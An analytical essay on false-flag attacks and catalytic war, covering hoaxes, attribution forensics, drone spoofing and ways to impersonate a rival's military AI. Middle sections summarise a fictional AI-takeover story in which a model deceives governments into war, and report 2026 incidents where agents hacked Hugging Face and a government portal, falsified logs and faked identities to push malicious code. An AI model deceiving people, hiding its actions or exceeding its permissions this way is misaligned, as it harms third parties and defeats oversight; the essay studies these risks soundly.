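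In November 2008, a phone call was enough to put Pakistan's air force on high alert. Gunmen began attacking Mumbai on 26 November and killed 171 people, by Reuters' count the following month. India blamed militants from Pakistan. On 28 November, with the attack still under way, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted at once against those responsible. For the next 24 hours, Pakistan kept its air force on what the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* called its "highest alert", according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. *Mumbai attacks* (Phadnis, 2011) reports that Pakistan also scrambled fighter jets.

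India and Pakistan gave conflicting accounts of the call. Mukherjee called it a hoax and said he had last spoken to Zardari in May. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that it came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Two other Pakistani officials anonymously told reporters that Mukherjee himself had made the call, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Indian FM denies call to Pakistani president*. India accused Pakistan of leaking the story. A leaked American embassy cable from that December suggested that India's foreign ministry may have accidentally added to the confusion.

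None of this establishes that an armed group made the call, but the case is still the best guide to what a small group could do, because the call required so little. It also depended on the massacre, since a threatening call from an Indian minister would have been much harder to believe in a quiet week. Johnson describes a similar hypothetical sequence, in which a propaganda campaign follows a terrorist attack that has already brought two nuclear powers into a crisis.

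A fairly ordinary precaution stopped the hoaxer from reaching Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, soon after he had reached another country's president. American officials ran checks and did not put him through, RNZ reports, citing *Dawn*.

Pakistan's reaction helped to expose the hoax. Its air force watched for an Indian attack but did not attack first, while its diplomats asked Western capitals to restrain India. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, Rice telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. Mukherjee said that he first heard about it from "third countries". A private threat is difficult to deny because the person who supposedly made it doesn't know it exists. Mukherjee learned of this one because Pakistan complained to other governments and one of them asked him about it.

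According to RNZ, some world leaders feared that the two countries might go to war by accident. If it had noticed the Pakistani alert without knowing about the call, India might have started the spiral of precautions that Kahn described.

The AWD News story that drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister in 2016 was a weaker deception than the call, because Israel could see the story and there was no massacre to make it believable. It also led to no reported military alert. In both cases, one powerful man acted on the deception before the people responsible for checking it had done so.

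Others can also try to frame an armed group. Johnson recalls that in 2014 people in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received a false text alert about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant. Someone also posted a video of a masked man, supposedly an Islamic State fighter, beside looping footage of an explosion. A state could use similar fakes to blame an armed group for its own attack, and the attacked state would then pursue a few dozen fugitives instead of a government.

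None of these deceptions was clearly meant to start a war. The Mumbai caller comes closest, because he threatened a nuclear-armed state with attack while a massacre was under way. But he may only have wanted to frighten Pakistan into arresting militants, or he may have been a reckless prankster. Whoever wrote the AWD News story may just have wanted readers. The Qatar hackers seem to have wanted a diplomatic rupture, and they got one. The call and the AWD News story might still have led to a war, so a government that knows what a hoaxer wanted may still misjudge how dangerous the hoax is.

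### An AI with reasons of its own

An AI system could be the third party if it had goals that its makers did not intend and could pursue them for a long time without being stopped. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and no risk of shutdown, and governments are better able than anyone else to deny an AI these things. But they would have to work together, because an AI that had copied itself to several countries would survive in any country that refused to help. The AI might want a war between two great powers because it could gain whichever side won. The two powers would not share what they knew about it, and they would use up weapons that they could otherwise turn on it. Each would also feel pressure to hand more of its forces to AI systems with less testing.

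The RAND players wanted China's help against the uncontrolled agents. This offers some indirect support for the idea, since an AI in the agents' position would have had good reason to prevent that cooperation.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a short story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, illustrates the argument. The story opens in February 2025. A company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, which secretly develops its own goals. U3 takes over the company's data centres, slips a copy of itself to a foreign intelligence service, and prepares a biological weapon. It expects to win an open fight with humanity, but fears that what remains of the world's armies could destroy the bases it plans to build. So it decides to let the great powers use up their weapons on each other first.

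U3 plants evidence that convinces American intelligence that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and it leads China's leaders to believe that the United States plans to strike the Chinese AI industry. Each lie fits something the victim has seen for itself, such as the growing American presence in the Pacific. U3 then imitates a commander's voice and orders an American ship to strike a Chinese base. The officer on board checks the authentication codes, finds them valid and approves the strike. The president never ordered it, but he does not want to admit a mistake to voters, so he persuades Congress to authorize force. Within two weeks the two countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles.

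The president knows that he did not order the strike and could tell Beijing so, but he chooses war because it now looks politically easier than the truth. In the cases of catalytic war that Kobe and Johnson describe, the attacked state is mistaken about who struck it, but here the accused state also helps to sustain the mistake.

Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and thinks it plausible, but he says it is not a prediction and admits that his guesses about such a scenario are "probably wildly off". U3's plan only partly works in the story. U3 aims for a nuclear war, but national security officials become suspicious about how the fighting started, and a nuclear exchange begins to look unlikely. After U3 releases its pathogens, the United States and China arrange an emergency treaty against their common enemy.

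There are also good reasons to doubt that a real AI would try this. A war between great powers would wreck power stations, chip factories and data centres, which the AI needs more than people do. In the story, explosions hit data centres in China. An AI with copies in safe places might accept the loss, but it would already be powerful. U3 controls much of the world's computing power and has a weapon that can end civilization, so it hardly needs a war. A much weaker AI might need a war but be unable to provoke one. The danger would come from an AI that could deceive two governments but was still too weak to defy them, and nobody knows whether any AI would stay at that stage for long.

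War might also make governments more watchful. They would probably disconnect networks, guard data centres and treat any strange computer behaviour as possible enemy action. Other AI systems could also expose the plot. In Clymer's story, a competitor's model accuses U3, but officials dismiss the warning because OpenEye's competitors have an obvious interest in slowing it down. Officials could plausibly miss a true warning this way, but an AI would be rash to count on it.

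U3 persuades each government that the other's leaders are planning aggression, rather than disguising its work as a malfunction. That seems sensible for an AI, because a staged rogue-AI attack would lead every government to look for rogue AIs, including among its own systems, and might bring about the cooperation that the real culprit wanted to prevent. An AI that nobody suspects therefore has less reason than a state or an armed group to use this disguise. If it came under suspicion, blaming another country's AI would become more attractive, because that would direct the search elsewhere. U3 prepares a different excuse. If OpenEye catches it, it will claim to be the victim of an outside hacker who tampered with it.

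### What AI agents did in 2026

Real AI agents committed hostile acts in 2026 that nobody had ordered, for much pettier reasons than U3's. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

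Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on them found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

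About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its systems using credentials, such as passwords, that its users had left exposed online, together with flaws in the company's software. OpenAI's technical report says they also copied four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained by the intended route. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

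The 700 agents also didn't need to share a hostile aim. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realized the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. They showed very little of the hatred or ambition of a fictional rogue AI, but Hugging Face's systems were still compromised.

Some of the agents also falsified logs, which VOA, citing Reuters, reported as an attempt to conceal their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. But whenever the agents explained why in their written reasoning, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. That reasoning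 may not reveal every motive. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the investigators' account, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. On 17 July, OpenAI could still have said in good faith that it did not know of any involvement by its agents, even though a security tool had flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test on 27 June. The staff on call had decided that they did not need to stop it. This kind of uncertainty can last for days, and it would delay an accused government's denial.

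In an earlier incident, on 19 June Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, but did not notify the agency in charge of the portal until 10 September, nearly three months after it happened. They sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon.

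Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. He directed his anger at the company and apparently didn't treat the incident as an American attack. His restraint is poor evidence of how a government would react to a deadly attack by a rival's military AI, because Australia and the United States are allies, nobody died, and OpenAI had admitted what happened, which a state falsely accused of a staged attack couldn't do.

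The clearest case of AI agents deceiving people comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

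In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

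Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and arranged for the developers' safety filters for hacking to be switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had instructions for solving the task properly. AISI still does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it was not knowingly deceiving a real person.

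| Incident in 2026 | When the agents acted | When the operator recognized it | When the affected party learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September |
| AISI exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | After 28 July, before AISI published its report |

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes both serious attacks and ordinary cheating, and it can't be converted to a rate because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

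No agent tried to frame a state in any of the three incidents described here. The AISI agent used the identities of fictitious people to get code approved, not to get anyone blamed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used real users' credentials, so an investigator could have suspected innocent people at first. But the agents took those credentials to gain access, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence who got blamed.

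So far, the incidents are weak evidence that an AI would provoke a war for its own purposes, but better evidence of what a state or an armed group could do with similar agents. OpenAI's technical report warns that hostile actors may use groups of autonomous agents in their own attacks. These actors would already have political ambitions, so their attacks would not depend on an AI developing any.

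## How an attack can be made to look like a rival's AI

A third party could forge the outward signs of a rival's AI, attack with tools taken from the rival, or interfere with the rival's real system until it strikes on its own. Investigators have exposed attacks that used forged signs or someone else's tools, and in 2026 electronic interference sent real attack drones into countries that nobody had meant to hit. No one has shown that any of these cases involved an attempt to imitate a military AI, but they are still the best available guide to how hard each kind of imitation is and how investigators detect it.

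### Copying the outward signs

A forger only needs to know which signatures investigators will look for, and doesn't need access to the accused state. A signature is any observable trace, physical or digital, that points to an attack's origin.

On 9 February 2018, malicious software called Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *The Olympic false flag* (2018), by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the software shut down display monitors and the Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. The part of the program that erased files resembled earlier work by Lazarus, a hacking group that investigators link to North Korea. Kaspersky's analysts thought this resemblance was weak evidence, but they also found evidence that looked much stronger. Microsoft's programming tools automatically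 write a header into most programs, listing the tools and parts used to build them. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in a Lazarus program, as if the same people had built both.

The analysts then compared the header with the rest of the program. As Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains, the header fitted a program built with an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the code contained a startup routine that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a component that did not exist when the old version came out. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus. The analysts also found a second version of the file-erasing program, with a genuine header, which someone in France had uploaded to a scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it just after striking hotels in Pyeongchang. The analysts think the attackers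 were in such a hurry that they forgot to add the forged header.

The forged header failed because it didn't match the rest of the program, but it still caused confusion for a while. Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February, found it too good to be true and published its case against it in March. In the meantime, other companies pointed out similarities to Lazarus and to Chinese groups. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky also found evidence suggesting APT28, a group widely believed to work for the Russian government. Recorded Future, a company that studies cyber threats, argues that analysts can reach the wrong conclusion when their standard for similarity is too low, because even an exact measure of how much code two programs share needs an expert to interpret it.

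Kaspersky's analysis showed that the North Korean clue was false but didn't identify the real culprit. A month was reasonably quick for a company investigating a ruined ticket system, but it would be very slow for a government deciding whether to retaliate. But forging the signs of a military AI would involve more than faking a header, because the accused state's system presumably has its own patterns of timing, target choice and error, and a forger would have to make all of these fit together.

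Forgers can also invent an event. Large ships on international voyages broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and public websites collect the broadcasts. Warships don't have to do this, but many do in busy waters. In February 2021, these records showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres off the Swedish coast, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found a pattern in the false messages and searched a worldwide database for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels had tracks with the same pattern.

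Bergman could check 15 of the ships, from seven countries, against satellite images taken at the time. Wherever the search had flagged a track as false, the image showed no such ship. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images showed them at their broadcast positions. One set of false tracks put the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but the satellite image of that spot showed none of them.

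Many of the false tracks looked plausible, and some were provocative. In confirmed and suspected fakes, 11 warships from NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian waters or disputed waters around Crimea, while two Russian warships seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. A double-sided attack would need this sort of false evidence against both sides, although no physical attack accompanied these tracks.

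On 18 and 19 June 2021, a false track showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* sailing to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam showed that the ship was in port at Odessa. On 23 June the *Defender* did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces claimed that they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship was broadcasting its true position. Bergman points out that if it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

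Nobody has established who made the tracks. Engadget reports that analysts thought the data pointed to a single perpetrator, possibly Russia. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that he suspected someone was sending the *Defender*'s crew a message. The tracks were fairly easy to refute because no ship was where they showed one. An attack with a copied weapon is harder to dismiss because it leaves a real crater and wreckage.

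The Shahed-136 is a cheap Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes. The United States has built a near-copy called LUCAS, which it first used in combat during strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026). The American military openly says it modelled LUCAS on the Iranian drone. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that the military plans to mass-produce LUCAS.

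On 15 March, Iran's joint military command accused the United States and Israel of attacking civilian sites in the region with LUCAS drones, which are copies of Iran's Shahed, to frame Iran. The Tribune's *Tehran alleges US, Israel using rebranded Shahed kamikaze drone copies* reports that the accusation mentioned suspicious attacks in Turkey, Kuwait and Iraq. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made a similar charge, according to StratNews Global's *Drone War, Where Everybody Is Copying From Everybody Else*. Neither report cites wreckage or other physical evidence that a copy hit any of these places. The military spokesman noted that Britain's defence ministry had said a drone that struck a British air base in Cyprus was not launched from Iran. But one of Iran's allies could have launched a genuine Shahed from elsewhere.

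Iran was also firing many drones of its own. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles detected over the United Arab Emirates alone between 1 and 8 March. Without specific evidence otherwise, a drone that looked like a Shahed and exploded in the Gulf that month was far more likely to be Iranian than American.

Iran repeated the argument in November. Kuwait's military said it had engaged hostile drones over its territory, blamed Iran for them, and said debris from the site the drones hit had killed two Italians. Iran denied any role, and on 30 November a foreign ministry spokesman called the attack a false flag (Xinhua, *Iran describes deadly drone attack on Kuwait as "false-flag" operation*, 2026). He demanded evidence from Iran's accusers, but Xinhua does not report any for his own claim.

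These accusations are unproven, but they have become harder to dismiss outright because a good copy of the Shahed exists. The copy could help a third party frame Iran, or help Iran deny an attack it had ordered. The shape of the wreckage used to be fairly good evidence of where a Shahed came from, but it is now weaker evidence.

### Using the rival's own tools

A third party can steal a rival's tools instead of forging them. The clearest documented example is Turla, a hacking group that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suspects is based in Russia. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber response team, reports that the EU identified operations by Turla in July 2026 and linked the group to the FSB, Russia's security service.

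NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency, describes how Turla acquired two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that were very likely Iranian. Turla first tried them on computers it had already broken into with its own software, then used them on new victims. It also broke into the Iranian group's operational systems and took lists of victims, passwords, records of what the operators typed, and the code it needed to build the tools itself. In some cases it sent its own software to victims through Iranian control servers. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) names the Iranian group as APT34, citing the security company Symantec. According to the NCSC, the people behind the tools almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

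Turla still did not know everywhere the Iranians had been. It scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for back doors they had left behind, and investigators recovered a record of the results from one of Turla's victims. The tools were Iranian, but Turla often connected to them from its own computers. Investigators saw servers linked to Turla connect to some copies and Iranian-linked servers connect to others. In some cases an Iranian-linked address seemed to have installed the tool, and Turla connected to it later.

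The case is not a clear false flag, because the NCSC concluded that Turla was using the tools to collect intelligence for itself, and the advisory does not suggest that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. The published uncertainty was also more about who had made the tools than who was using them. The NCSC first wrote about Turla's use of Neuron and Nautilus in November 2017, but it did not announce that the tools were very likely Iranian until October 2019, after it had evidence from additional victims. A victim that could examine only its own computers might have found Iranian tools and investigated no further.

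Turla had to steal its tools, but many AI models are available to anyone. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, learned that government bodies had received emails claiming to be from a ministry representative. The emails carried a program called LAMEHUG, which collected documents and information about the victim's computer. The program sent Qwen, a Chinese AI model, written descriptions of what it needed and ran the commands that came back, according to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). Qwen is an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. LAMEHUG used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls the program the first known malware to build an AI model directly into its attack in this way.

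CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG to APT28 with moderate confidence, and SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) says that Russia's special services control the group. CERT-UA is part of SSSCIP, a Ukrainian agency, so this is not independent confirmation. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the link. Even someone who doubts the Russian link has no reason to suspect China just because the program called a Chinese model.

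Anthropic says that in September 2025 it discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, its own model, to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which calls the group GTG-1002, confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had "high confidence" in the Chinese link. Anthropic's report describes the operation in detail but does not explain the evidence for that link, so here too the public has to rely on the investigators' word.

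The pace of the attack would have suggested to a victim that a machine was doing the work, but not who was directing it. The other tools would not have helped much to identify the group, because most were open-source security tools that anyone can obtain. Anthropic was in a better position than any single victim because it ran the model and could study how the group used it. Attackers can be exposed this way only when a company hosts the model, because an attacker running an open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to the developer.

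A model's country of origin therefore does not show where its user is from. A group linked to China used an American model, and a group linked to Russia used a Chinese one against Ukraine. If a government announces that a Chinese AI has attacked it, the culprit may be the Chinese government or someone else who downloaded a Chinese model. Or nobody may have ordered the attack, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

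### Stealing a military model

A secret military model would be much more incriminating, because only its owner should have the weights. A third party that stole them would be using the rival's own tool, as Turla did, and could reproduce the model's characteristic decisions and mistakes by running it instead of working them out from the outside.

But a thief would need more than the model's weights. GTG-1002 had to build a framework around Claude that gave it tools, kept track of each attack and carried results from one session to the next. A military AI would depend even more on the systems around it, including its sensors, instructions, communications and the software that connects it to a weapon, and it might behave differently without them. The thief would also need a weapon, and would have to launch the attack from somewhere the accused state's forces could have reached. The stolen copy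 would gradually go out of date as the owner changed the original.

The attacked state also has to recognize the model for the imitation to persuade it, and it may never have seen the model in action. If its spies had already collected examples of the model's behaviour, the stolen copy might match them closely. If they had not, the third party would need to point out the likeness somehow, and a tip about a secret weapon should make investigators ask who sent it.

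Theft would also complicate the accused state's defence. Its engineers could check all the copies they knew about and show that none had taken part. If they knew of the theft, they could say so, but they might not be believed. If they did not know, they might mistakenly conclude that one of their own copies had escaped, and their government might then apologize for an attack it had not carried out.

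### Making the rival's real system act

A third party does not need to forge evidence if it can make the rival's real AI system attack. The weapon and the wreckage are then authentic, and the attacked state is mistaken only about the cause. It thinks the AI malfunctioned or obeyed an order, when the third party interfered with it.

Drones used as weapons have already ended up in the wrong country. Many long-range drones navigate by satellite signals, which a ground transmitter can disrupt. WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026) distinguishes jamming, which overwhelms the real signals so that a drone loses its guidance, from spoofing, which feeds it false signals so that it miscalculates its position.

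In March 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to attack Russian oil ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia early on 25 March. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that the Estonian military was fairly confident the drone carried explosives. Nobody was hurt, but the government met in emergency session. The head of Estonia's internal security service confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian, and the foreign minister said nobody had aimed it at Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause of all three crashes.

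It is less clear whether Russia wanted the drones to go there. After a NATO jet shot down another Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, Ukraine accused Russia of continuing to redirect Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* quotes a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson saying that Moscow does this "on purpose". Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports a narrower claim from Estonia's military, which blamed heavy Russian jamming and spoofing for the conditions in which the drone strayed. Spoofing could protect a Russian port by leading drones away from it, and some would then cross a border even if no one in Russia had planned it.

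The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, favours the side-effect explanation. It points out that Ukraine had launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia and relatively few had strayed into neighbouring countries. Russia has too few conventional air defences for attacks on that scale and relies heavily on electronic interference. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and small navigational errors grow over a long flight. The crashes can therefore be explained without assuming a plot, but deliberate diversion remains possible, since Russia might redirect only a few drones to avoid being caught.

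Another stray drone supports the same reading. In September 2026, NATO aircraft shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) identifies it as a Gerbera. President Gitanas Nausėda said Ukrainian interference had most likely pushed it off a course towards Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Defensive interference accounts for stray drones from both armies without the need to invent a motive, such as Ukraine wanting NATO to fight Russia.

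Russia exploited the Ukrainian strays either way. Russian media claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, and Russia's foreign intelligence service publicly threatened Latvia. In Latvia, a crash near an oil storage site in May helped bring down the government. But exploiting an accident does not prove that someone arranged it, because a third party can exploit an accident within hours, and one that had caused it would probably do the same.

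These incidents remained manageable largely because Ukraine admitted that the drones were its own, apologized and was on good terms with the countries they hit. Between two hostile states, the same admission might have been taken as a confession. To divert a drone this way deliberately, a third party would need only a powerful enough transmitter in the right area, not access to the drone. But it would have little control over the result, so the method is poorly suited to hitting a particular target. The March drones landed near a lake, in a village and on a chimney. The interference also leaves traces. Military Times mentions an investigation that located the origin of false navigation signals in the region.

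These cases involved navigation, not an AI's judgement. Someone might also attack a weapon that chose its own targets by deceiving its sensors, so that it mistook a harmless object for a threat, or by tampering with its training data. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) includes spoofing and data poisoning among the ways that control of nuclear forces might fail. A third party would probably need to be near the weapon to deceive its sensors. Tampering with training data could require help from inside the accused state months or years before the attack, and the saboteur could not be sure when the fault would appear or whether the developers would find it first.

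A saboteur could also give a rival's AI false instructions. GTG-1002 is a limited example. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude is trained to avoid harmful behaviour, but it carried out much of the attack. However, the operators had access to Claude as ordinary customers, while a saboteur would have to get into a military network before instructing its AI. That intrusion might leave records that would clear the accused state, if somebody found them and other governments believed them.

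If a third party successfully tampered with a state's real system, it would mislead that state as well. The state's records would show that the system fired, so its leaders might confirm the third party's story in good faith until somebody suspected sabotage. After a forgery, they could at least discover that their weapons had never left their bases.

### Access, likeness and exposure

The closest imitations need the most access, although navigation interference is a partial exception because someone can cause it from a distance.

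| Method | Access needed | How close the imitation is | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying outward signs | None to the accused state's systems, but knowledge of what investigators look for | Partial, since the copied signs must match everything else | A mismatch inside the program, an image of an empty sea, or unfamiliar parts in the wreckage |
| Using a public AI model | An account or a download | Weak evidence against any state | The records of the company that hosts the model |
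| Using stolen tools or military weights | A break-in or an insider | Close, but without the rest of the accused state's system | Connections from the thief's own computers, or evidence of the theft |
| Interfering with navigation | A transmitter within range | The weapon is real, but the thief of its course controls it poorly | Measurements of the false signals |
| Tampering with sensors, data or instructions | From physical proximity to deep access inside the accused state | The weapon and its behaviour are both real | Traces of tampering, many of them in the accused state's own records |

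False flags are probably harder to expose than they appear from the known cases, because a successful one would be recorded as someone else's attack. The deceivers in those cases also risked little, since a spy caught using borrowed tools loses only an operation.

Outsiders have a good chance of detecting a crude imitation. Independent analysts showed that the North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer was false, and public satellite images disproved the false ship tracks. But if someone tampers with a real military AI, much of the evidence may be on the accused state's computers. The attacked state cannot inspect them, and the accused state has a reason to keep their contents secret.

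## Which signs of origin are hardest to fake

After an attack, investigators may find many signs that point to the accused state's AI, but a third party could have planted any of them. Four questions help separate strong signs from weak ones: what resources a forgery would take, what access it would need, how many independent observers the forger would have to fool, and whether the forger knows that anyone is watching for the sign.

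Cost is the least useful test on its own, because a state that hopes to set two great powers against each other can afford an expensive forgery. Access is a better test, since even a well-funded forger may be unable to get into a rival's command network. Observers are independent only if they rely on different instruments or sources. If ten governments repeat one radar report, the forger needs to fool only one radar crew.

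By the last test, the same trace can be good evidence in one case and worthless in another. Attackers sometimes accidentally leave details of their own computers in a program, such as file locations or the time they built the program. In a guide to attribution, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) points out that these details are good evidence if the attackers overlooked them, but not if they planted them. Attackers therefore have an obvious reason to forge traces that experts are known to trust. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports Kaspersky's view that the forgers of the North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer expected someone to find the clue and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

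### Traces that are cheap to plant

*Wave your false flags!* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) describes how analysts link a cyberattack to a group. If analysts have enough of a group's programs, they may be able to infer its working hours, and so its time zone, from when it built them. They also look at the language of any text in the code, passages reused from earlier programs, the network addresses the attackers connect from, and any claim of responsibility. A forger can imitate most of these signs without access to the accused state.

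Cloud Atlas, a spying group exposed in 2014, scattered contradictory clues about its origin through its software. The BlackBerry version contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", while the Android version contained Hindi characters. The group seemed to connect mainly from South Korean addresses, but most of these belonged to home routers it had broken into. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade report that researchers think its members were probably Russian speakers. The clues may have wasted investigators' time, but they pointed to too many places to frame anyone, and someone trying to start a war would need clues that agreed.

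Claims of responsibility are even easier to fake. In April 2015, a group calling itself CyberCaliphate, which claimed to support Islamic State, interrupted the broadcasts of the French television network TV5Monde. Nobody had heard of the group before the previous December. The security company FireEye later found that the website carrying data from the attack was in the same block of internet addresses as servers used by APT28. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade do not treat the connection as proven. If it is right, hackers working for a state posed as an armed group, and their own small mistakes exposed them.

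Turla, the group that took over Iranian spying tools, had tried a cruder trick in November 2012. Staff at a European organization had begun to investigate a breach but left the affected computers connected. Turla used its access to install Quarian, a rare Chinese program that contacted servers in Beijing, and then deleted its own software. The investigators spent many hours following the Chinese trail. Quarian fails all four tests as a sign of Chinese involvement. Turla already had the program and did not need to control the servers in Beijing. It had one team to fool, and it knew that the team was searching the computers where it left the evidence.

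A sign of origin that is harder to obtain is not necessarily more reliable. In 2015, an unidentified attacker that Kaspersky called TigerMilk broke into Peruvian institutions with programs signed using a stolen digital certificate, a file that identifies a program's publisher. Stuxnet's makers had used the same certificate. It had expired in 2010, so it could no longer help the programs get past security controls, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to get Stuxnet's makers blamed. They never learned how TigerMilk obtained it. The certificate was much harder to obtain than a line of Hindi, but a copy worked as well as the original. Source code can be copied too. According to The Intercept (2017), Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Costin Raiu warned that a spy agency could steal another agency's code and use it as its own.

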